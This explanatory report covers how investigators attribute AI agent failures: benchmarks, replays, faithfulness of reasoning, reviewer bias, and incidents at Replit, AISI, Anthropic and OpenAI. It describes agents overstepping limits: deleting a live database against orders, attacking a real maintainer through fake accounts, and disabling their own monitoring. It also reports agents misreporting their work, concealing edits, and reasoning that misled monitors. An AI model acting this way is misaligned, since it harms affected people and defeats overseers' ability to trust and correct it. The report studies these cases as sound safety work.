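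The content of the claims is a bigger concern. About a third stated an outcome, such as all tests passing. One agent made this claim after searching the test files for certain words, without running any tests. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no command to do so. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found a supporting action for only 36. They had chosen the sample to cover a range of verdicts, so this share does not apply to reports in general. A language model had judged 66 of the same claims supported, so an organisation that uses a model to check agents' reports against their logs may greatly overestimate how many claims are supported.

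Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared agents' reports with the plans they had written beforehand. On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because when every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, no report can match the plan better than it matches the log. The comparison also reduced all actions to six broad types, such as reading and writing. Even so, the pattern suggests that when an agent reports completing a planned step, reviewers should check that the log contains the action. BankGPT, for example, planned to confirm the customer's income and later claimed to have done so, but the log records only that it opened an old file.

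### Locating the decisive step

Reading long logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to get models to find the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, the first widely used test of this task. It defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts.

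Later benchmarks changed the task or the evidence. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find every error in a run and name its type. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which supplies the inputs each component received as well as its outputs. Who&When Pro, also from 2026, contains runs in which researchers planted an error. The highest score on it cited in this report comes from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026).

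| Benchmark | Size | How researchers fixed the correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failures | Three experts read the logs and reached consensus | Agent 53.5%, step 14.2% |
| TRAIL | 148 runs with 841 errors | Four annotators with software expertise marked each error | Place and type together: 18% on research questions, 5% on software tasks |
| TraceElephant | 220 failures | Experts labelled separately, then discussed uncertain cases | Agent 66.7%, step 33.3%, with reruns allowed |
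| Who&When Pro | 6,257 failures with text logs | Researchers planted the error, so they knew its place | Step 88.5% |

The first two rows show how models from 2024 and early 2025 performed. The two scores for Who&When come from different methods. Models named the responsible agent most reliably when they saw the whole log at once, but found the exact step most reliably when they read one step at a time. On logs of ten steps or fewer, a random guess at the step was right 19% of the time, more often than a model that saw the whole log at once. On the longest logs, of roughly 90 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

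The labels are uncertain too. Who&When's three expert annotators spent 84 hours on them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They had to imagine how a run would have gone if a mistake had been corrected. TRAIL's annotators found an average of five to six errors per run, so a reviewer who finds one should not assume that it caused the failure.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests corrections by rerunning the system instead of asking experts to imagine the results. A model given the right answer proposes a correction to each step in turn, and the system continues from there. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive one. The researchers also planted errors in successful runs. They trained a small model on more than 2,000 runs labelled in these two ways, and it outperformed the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18% on Who&When.

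Chance can distort labels of this kind. If an agent would succeed on 20% of fresh attempts without any correction, a useless correction has a 20% chance of appearing to work. After three useless corrections, the chance that at least one has appeared to work is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Because the procedure stops at the first success, these chance successes bias its labels towards the beginning of the run. Repeating each rerun several times would reduce the problem but take more computation.

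The most useful result for log design comes from TraceElephant. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the system description from the logs, leaving only each component's output, one method's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at identifying the agent that caused a failure and from 30% to 17% at identifying the step. A log of outputs shows that the checker passed the mortgage but not which income figure it received, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the checker made the error or was given the wrong figure.

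Chen and colleagues also assign blame by a different rule. If a later component is supposed to catch an error and fails to, they treat that failure as the decisive step. BankGPT's decisive step would then be step 5, but it would be step 3 under the definition used for Who&When. More logging would not settle this disagreement, which is about what the checker was supposed to do.

The 88.5% in the last row is the figure least relevant to a real investigation. Duan and colleagues' system is a simple classifier that uses the words and word fragments in each step. When they trained and tested it on the natural failures in TraceElephant, it found the right step only 27% of the time. Planted errors probably have recognisable wording that ordinary mistakes lack, although the much larger training set may also have contributed to the higher score.

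A method can even score well at identifying the step that caused a failure without reading the log's contents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. A rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable. No step had made failure unavoidable, so by convention the point where the agent gave up was labelled as the cause, and that point is usually near the end.

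Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures, or 11%. Investigators should therefore be free to answer that no single step was decisive, because if a form requires them to name one, they will name one even when there wasn't one.

### Whether the blamed step changed the outcome

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure how much each step in an agent's failed run contributed to the failure. They restart the agent many times from successive points in the run and record how often it succeeds. Let V(t) be the chance of success after step t. The loss at that step is V(t−1) − V(t). Dividing this loss by V(0), the chance of success at the start, gives the step's share of the failure. V is zero at the end of a failed run, so the shares add up to one.

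Suppose the bank does this for the mortgage case and counts a suitable recommendation as a success.

| Restart point | Chance of a suitable recommendation | Loss at this step | Share of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | | |
| After the plan (step 2) | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| After the assistant adopts the old income (step 3) | 20% | 50 points | 71% |
| After the catalogue search (step 4) | 20% | 0 | 0 |
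| After the checker passes the mortgage (step 5) | 0% | 20 points | 29% |

Most of the loss occurs at step 3, but there was still a real chance to recover at the checker. A table like this shows shared responsibility better than blaming a single step does.

Shen and colleagues built curves like this for 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using an average of 331 restarts for each. They then asked four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to read the runs and mark the first mistake. At 66% of the steps the models marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The models also disagreed. Two of the older ones, GPT-5.5 and o3, chose the same step in 21 of 57 runs. A human with a software background did not clearly do better. The researchers tested ten of the steps that person marked, and the chance of success did not fall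 at five of them.

Despite these results, the readers may still have been right about where the mistakes were, because the measure compares each action with the agent's own usual behaviour. If BankGPT adopted the old income in every run, its chance of success would be 20% from the start, and step 3 would show no loss. A bank would still be right to call that step an error and fix it. An agent that always fails at a task has no decisive step by this measure, because its chance of success is zero from the start and cannot fall.

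Shen and colleagues chose the measure to decide when to abandon a run and start again. In their calculations, restarting at the measured point raised the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a model had placed the first mistake lowered it slightly. For an investigator, the narrower lesson is that a persuasive account of where a run went wrong is a hypothesis, and that a rerun can refute the claim that a different action at that step would have saved the run.

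### Rerunning the case with one thing changed

A counterfactual test is a way to find out what would have happened if one element had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They say anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure should restore the run at that point, change only that part and let the agent continue.

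For BankGPT, staff could restore the run just before step 3 and put the correct income in the customer's file. They would then repeat the run many times with the old figure and many times with the correct one. If the assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage in 80% of the runs with the old figure and 10% of the runs with the correct one, staff could conclude that the old figure makes bad advice more likely.

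The bank can also estimate the chance that a correct file would have prevented this customer's bad recommendation. Of every 100 runs with the old figure, 80 end in a bad recommendation, and at most ten of those would have done so with the correct figure as well. The correct figure would therefore have prevented at least 70 of the 80. If the customer's run was typical, the chance is at least 87.5%. The bank could test the other two explanations in the same way, by changing the catalogue's order or the prompt template.

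*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) automates a related test. The software regenerates a step with the same model, runs the agent from that point and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. It can also divide responsibility between steps that cause harm only in combination. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the evidence for it so far comes from artificial cases with known causes.

Changing only the history can create a situation that would never arise. If BankGPT had already emailed the application form, the customer would still have it after staff deleted that step from the history. The rerun would then show how the assistant behaves when its history doesn't match what happened. To measure the full effect of sending the form, staff would have to restart from a point before BankGPT sent it.

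### What defeats a replay

The most common obstacle is random sampling. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually draws from those probabilities, so two runs from the same point can diverge after a few words. Setting the randomness to zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the company Thinking Machines explains that a busy server processes requests in batches of varying size. Batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, which occasionally changes which word is chosen. A bank that rents its model cannot control the batch size, because it depends on who else is using the server.

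After 100 reruns, staff can estimate how often the assistant would give bad advice, which is enough to compare the two incomes. But they cannot recreate the customer's run exactly or prove that it would have gone differently.

Randomness also comes from the environment in which a system runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment with randomly failing tools at 24 points, and cryptographic hashes confirmed that the saved copies were identical. When they restored each state five times with the same random seed, the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

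The researchers had saved everything except the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that position, all 24 matched. An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have judged the replay perfect. The right comparison is with the original run, or with a fresh run that repeats every earlier step. The experiment used a fixed sequence of decisions with no model, and the final results never differed, so it does not show how often such omissions change a conclusion about a real agent.

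Conditions outside the system also change. By the time a customer complains, the bank has changed its rates, added products and perhaps corrected the customer's file. Even in a controlled setting, Shen and colleagues could exactly rebuild only 70 of 94 runs by repeating the recorded commands, because some programs print different values each time.

Staff can instead feed the agent the tool results stored in the log, but this works only while the agent repeats its original calls. With the corrected income, BankGPT would search the catalogue for different mortgages, and the log contains no results for that search. A dated copy of the catalogue would solve this problem, so it may be worth keeping alongside the log.

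Retired models are harder to work around. If the provider has withdrawn the version that advised the customer, a rerun on its successor tests a different system. A good result might mean only that the successor handles conflicting incomes better. A bank that expects disputes could ask in its contract for continued access to old versions, or run the important tests while the version is still available. Neither precaution helps if the complaint arrives years later and the provider has kept nothing.

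### Whether reasoning text gives the real reason

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Step 6 of the mortgage run is an example. This reasoning may not show why the model made a choice, even though it reads like a statement of motive, because a model can generate a plausible justification for a choice that had other causes.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's stated reasoning can omit what caused its answer. The researchers nudged models towards a particular answer, for instance by giving example questions whose correct answer was always option A, or by adding a user's remark that suggested an answer. The models often switched to the favoured answer. The largest drop in accuracy, 36 percentage points, came from a user's suggestion. The models' explanations gave other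 reasons for the new answer. Of 426 explanations for such answers, only one mentioned the nudge.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer often changed on some kinds of question, so the model was using the text there, but it hardly ever changed on others.

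Models trained to reason at length did somewhat better, but not well enough to rely on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

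The text is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a task too hard to do in one step forces a model to write out its reasoning. A chain of thought that adds up a customer's debts is probably part of the calculation, but a single sentence in favour of low monthly payments may well have had no effect on the model's answer.

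Research from 2026 suggests that whether a model openly corrects its own mistake depends partly on where the mistake appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen, Su and colleagues, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which the same false statement appeared either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. Models openly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. If BankGPT's reasoning passes over a wrong income without comment, a reviewer should not infer that the assistant considered the figure and accepted it. The result is also a reason for logs to preserve the source label attached to each piece of text in the model's context.

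A log may contain no reasoning for an investigator to examine. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions and found recorded thinking in only 670 of them (11.5%). The median passage was 40 characters long, which they take as a sign that the log held summaries rather than the original text. An investigator should therefore check whether a log contains the model's original reasoning or a shortened version.

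Asking the assistant afterwards does not recover what the log leaves out. A human adviser may remember something that nobody wrote down, but BankGPT would read the old conversation, if staff supplied it, and generate a new explanation without access to the computation behind the original answer. Its explanation might suggest something to test, as step 6 does. Staff could remove the template's preference for low monthly payments and rerun the case. If the assistant still recommended the interest-only mortgage as often as before, that preference was probably not the reason for the recommendation.

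### Reviewers who know how it ended

Human reviewers usually open a log after learning that something went wrong, and that knowledge also distorts their judgment. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked students to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Those who had been told that the British won put it at about 57%. The effect persisted in a further experiment in which participants tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

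Hindsight bias makes a harm seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes the decision behind it seem worse. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed the second effect in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), in which students judged decisions such as a surgeon's choice to perform a risky heart operation. The students all had the same facts about the risks, but they rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. The students who were asked about it agreed that the outcome should not count.

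Professional experience does not remove the bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took real cases that had ended in injury and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then had 112 anaesthetists review the cases. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. A bank's compliance team does a similar job when it reviews a log, and it also knows how badly the customer fared.

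In the mortgage case, a reviewer who knows about the complaint will see two conflicting incomes and wonder how anyone could have missed the conflict. The same kind of conflict may appear in hundreds of other conversations that ended well, for instance because the file was up to date and the customer had left out a partner's salary. The reviewer must also consider those conversations to judge fairly the checker or the manager who approved it.

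The bank could remove the outcomes from a mix of successful and failed runs and have someone who has not seen the complaint review them. Shen and colleagues set up a small version of this. Their human annotator, who did not know how the runs had ended, found a mistake in one of ten successful runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found mistakes in eight of the ten. The annotator also found no mistake in 7 of 30 failed runs. One annotator and 40 runs are too few to establish how well blind review works, but reviewers who see only failures cannot learn how often they would find fault with a successful run.

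## What reviews of real incidents have established

Investigators of real incidents have often had neither the complete log assumed for BankGPT nor a customer complaint like the one that led staff to the right conversation. Some had to search millions of logs before they knew how many incidents there were. The organisation searching the logs had often built the agent or set up the test in which it misbehaved.

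### An agent's account of a deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but on the ninth day it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

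Lemkin had a record of the conversation and posted parts of it online. Replit ran the service, so it could examine the commands and the backups. The conversation is good evidence of what Lemkin ordered and what the agent replied, but the only way to find out whether the backups were intact was to attempt a restore.

The agent's claim that it panicked, which attributes a human motive to it, cannot be tested in this way, but Replit did not need to know the real cause to prevent a repeat. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data from an agent's mistakes.

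### The UK test of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious case a year later. In a cybersecurity exercise, it asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately left them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise, and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) found no evidence of real-world harm.

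| Record | Who held it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | AISI's security team | The first alarm |
| Transcripts of 122 runs | AISI, which later shared them with Anthropic | The agents' actions and stated reasons |
| Activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project | GitHub | What the maintainer and other outsiders saw |
| Training data and methods | Anthropic | Possible causes that AISI could not examine |

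The security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, so no one had noticed the evidence in the transcripts. Once staff knew where to look, they quickly found the malicious submission, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

Automated scanning and expert reading then identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI also searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

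When people on GitHub challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity there to make it look harmless. A reviewer who saw only the edited page might have judged the agent too leniently. AISI could see the edit because it also had a record of the agent's run.

The review also exposed some of AISI's own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not complete the exercise within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation. In August, AISI still could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

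### What the replays added

In its transcript, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests that it attacked because it took them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) for AISI, tested this explanation by changing the information the model had and letting it continue.

They made use of compaction, a routine step in long runs in which the harness replaces earlier work with a summary so that the model has room to continue. The researchers took a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. Then they did two things with each version:

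- They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with software inventing the tools' responses so that nothing reached the real internet.
- They separately asked it questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation for further harmful actions as continuing. With a section telling it not to attack as well, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

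If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have greatly reduced the attacks. The replays showed that it did not, which nobody could have learned from the original transcript. They also showed a gap between what the models answered and what they did, although its size depends on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even though they answered that it would harm a real person. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap.

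The replays did not reproduce the incident exactly. In all their experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones. The experiments therefore showed that Mythos 5 would attack without those words, but not how much the words had contributed to the incident in July.

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers also keep. They saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real.

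That imbalance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was in fact a real person, and a model that concluded this had plenty of good arguments and little need for bad ones. The comparison between models is more persuasive, because Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

### Two reports on one model

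Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October as AISI's investigation, counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as having affected real people or organisations. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved well. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI (2026) defines alignment as "whether an AI model reliably acts as intended". AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

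AISI's evidence comes from 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. A transcript of good behaviour looks much the same whether or not the model would have behaved that way in real use.

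The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's replication of an earlier incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1% or less. The scenarios differed, so the rates need not agree, but readers would judge the newer models very differently depending on which figures they saw.

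It is even harder for an outsider to determine what in the training caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they lacked the training details needed to test this. Anthropic has those details, but it is also the company with the most to lose from the answer.

AISI is not neutral either, because it designed the test, enabled the internet access and wrote the faulty prompts. It admitted this in August, but its October investigation deliberately covered only the models' behaviour.

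### When a company searches its own logs

Anthropic had already reviewed a separate set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) corrected the number of incidents and the explanation for them.

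Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

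METR had not yet reported any findings, but preparing for its review had already improved the evidence. The first search was fast and incomplete because Anthropic reasonably wanted to disclose quickly. An outside reviewer who received only the transcripts behind the three disclosed incidents could have analysed them perfectly and still not learned of the fourth.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

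Three kinds of experiment led to the change. Anthropic edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript and reran it, and found that making it more obvious that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual tool outputs to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy in the incident. Finally, it examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

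One internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, which looks like good judgement in the transcript. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the runs, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Some questions remained open even with full access. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against the kind of explanation AISI later proposed for Mythos 5.

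Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A company that used such a monitor to choose which transcripts its staff should read would tend to miss the cases where a model's reasoning for why it was doing no harm was most convincing.

### A breach that a government learned of months later

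OpenAI has published more cases than Anthropic or AISI. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) put OpenAI's total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Readers cannot tell from this total how common the behaviour is without also knowing how many runs OpenAI searched and how it chose which cases to publish.

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

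Such a delay could occur because staff recognised a breach at once but took three months to report it, or because nobody read the log until September. The second is quite possible, since Anthropic took from January to August to find its fourth incident. The dates of the breach and the report do not by themselves establish when OpenAI knew or why the government heard so late.

The agent's log could not settle this either. It might show when the agent entered the portal, but an investigator would also need to know when a person first saw the run, whom that person told and who decided when to contact the government. An audit trail should record those facts, which matter legally where a reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. The portal's access records, if its operator kept them, could independently confirm the date of the breach but not when OpenAI understood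 it.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two further cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and admitted it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

### How independent the reviewers were

Anthropic's correction of its own July account is a point in favour of self-review. The company had the transcripts, the model and the training records, and it published conclusions less favourable to itself than its earlier ones. But readers had to trust it to choose the right transcripts and run the right experiments. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so others can question its reading of that run, but they cannot check its search through the other 481 million.

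Having an outside reviewer does not guarantee much more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October 2026, relied only on the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. METR's agreement on the four incidents is much broader.

| Reviewer and subject | Evidence | Main limit on the review |
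|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its four incidents | Transcripts, model internals and training records | It judged its own models and chose what to search |
| AISI, on the UK test | Unredacted transcripts and the models' full reasoning text | No information about training, and the test was its own |
| METR, on part of the risk report | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
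| METR, on the four incidents | Transcripts from beyond the incidents, and staff free to share confidential information | An initial term of eight weeks, which both sides can extend |

Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. That is reassuring about this review, but a right of veto matters most when a review is damaging, and the public might then never learn that the review existed. For the UK test, AISI has agreed to give METR the transcripts too, so an outsider can then check both organisations' accounts against the same material.

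### The comparison with air accidents

In aviation, regulators rather than companies decide what is recorded and how long it is kept. US rules require airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 parameters, including altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls. The rules set the range, accuracy and sampling rate for each parameter, such as eight samples a second for vertical acceleration. The recorder must keep the last 25 hours of data.

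After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, takes the flight recorder and reads it in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer help because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. Anthropic helped with AISI's investigation in a similar way. The board can compel a manufacturer to hand over evidence, but METR depends on an agreement that the company chose to sign.

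The board's purpose is also narrower than a court's. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules for accident investigations, the sole objective is prevention, not blame or liability. US law bars litigants from using the board's report in suits for damages. These rules make it easier for people to admit mistakes, while courts and regulators can still pursue the airline with other evidence. An AI company that publishes a frank account of its own failures has no comparable protection, so its lawyers have good reason to edit it.

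The analogy with aviation is limited because a crash is obvious without searching flight data, while some agents' incidents are visible only in the logs. Whoever searches those logs therefore determines how many incidents are counted. An independent board that received only the cases a company had already identified would still depend on that company to find incidents. The board would need the power to sample logs itself, or companies would need an automatic duty to report certain events.

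Investigators also know the physics of an aircraft well enough to reconstruct a flight from a fixed list of measurements, while no comparable list exists for a language model. However, investigators can restart a model hundreds of times from the same point, as AISI did, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft, although simulators help.

### A flight recorder for agents

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should have the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states. Without these records, they argued, investigators would struggle to discover how and why a system had caused an accident.

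For a language-model agent, the equivalents of sensor data are prompts and tool results, which a harness can record exactly. Internal states are harder to record. The closest substitute in a log is the model's reasoning text, if the log includes any, and that text led Anthropic to the wrong explanation in July. A black box for agents should still record it as a source of explanations to test.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, points out that most incident reporting relies on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. The paper sorts the possible causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators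 need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep this material and provide it on request.

The UK test had plausible causes in all three groups. AISI could examine the contextual ones, such as the faulty prompts and the open internet connection, because it had created them. It could study the model's reasoning through transcripts and replays. The system factors were left for Anthropic to examine. The test also suggests that the records kept should include every summary a harness writes during compaction. After compaction, the model works from the summary instead of the earlier record, so an investigator with only the full log cannot know what information the model still had when it acted.

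## What interaction logs show about use, and the limits privacy sets

A bank that finds one customer with an unsuitable mortgage will want to know how many others received similar advice. A regulator may want to know how often people ask AI systems for financial advice. Both questions concern thousands or millions of conversations. That is too many for staff to read, and the conversations contain much that customers would want to keep private from them.

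### How Clio turns conversations into categories

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Models read the conversations so that no person does. The table traces an invented conversation in which someone asks Claude whether an interest-only mortgage would suit an income of €30,000.

| Step | What Clio does | Result for this conversation |
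|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A model answers set questions about each conversation, leaving out private details. Software adds simple counts, such as the number of turns | "Asks which type of mortgage suits an income" |
| Grouping | Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers | Joins other questions about mortgages |
| Minimum size | Software discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts | Survives if enough other people asked something similar |
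| Description | A model reads a sample from the group and writes a title and summary without private details | "Compare mortgage types for home buyers" |
| Privacy check | Another model reads the summary and removes the group if any private information remains | Passes |
| Hierarchy | Software and a model arrange thousands of groups under broader headings | Appears under personal finance |

Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost them about $49.

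In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. The accuracy figure applies only to topics, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing it for judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, which the original tests did not cover.

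The privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. In 2026 Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of results it planned to publish, and they could not identify anyone. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could defeat the layered checks on a local copy of Clio and extract medical details from artificial conversations. They dispute that Anthropic's audit rules out such an attack. Anthropic considers the attack possible but too difficult to be worth attempting.

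Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, with weaker privacy protections. It switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. One search found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. They were part of a coordinated operation, which Anthropic shut down. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have missed the operation.

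Clio is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case because it identifies patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A bank could use such a tool to find that hundreds of customers ask about interest-only mortgages, but not to show that none of them received bad advice.

### What people use these systems for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a model then classified each message, using the ten messages before it as context. The researchers did not read any messages.

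"How People Use ChatGPT" reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up about 77% of conversations. Users asked for information or advice in about half of all messages, and asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, which would come to about 50 million a day at the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day.

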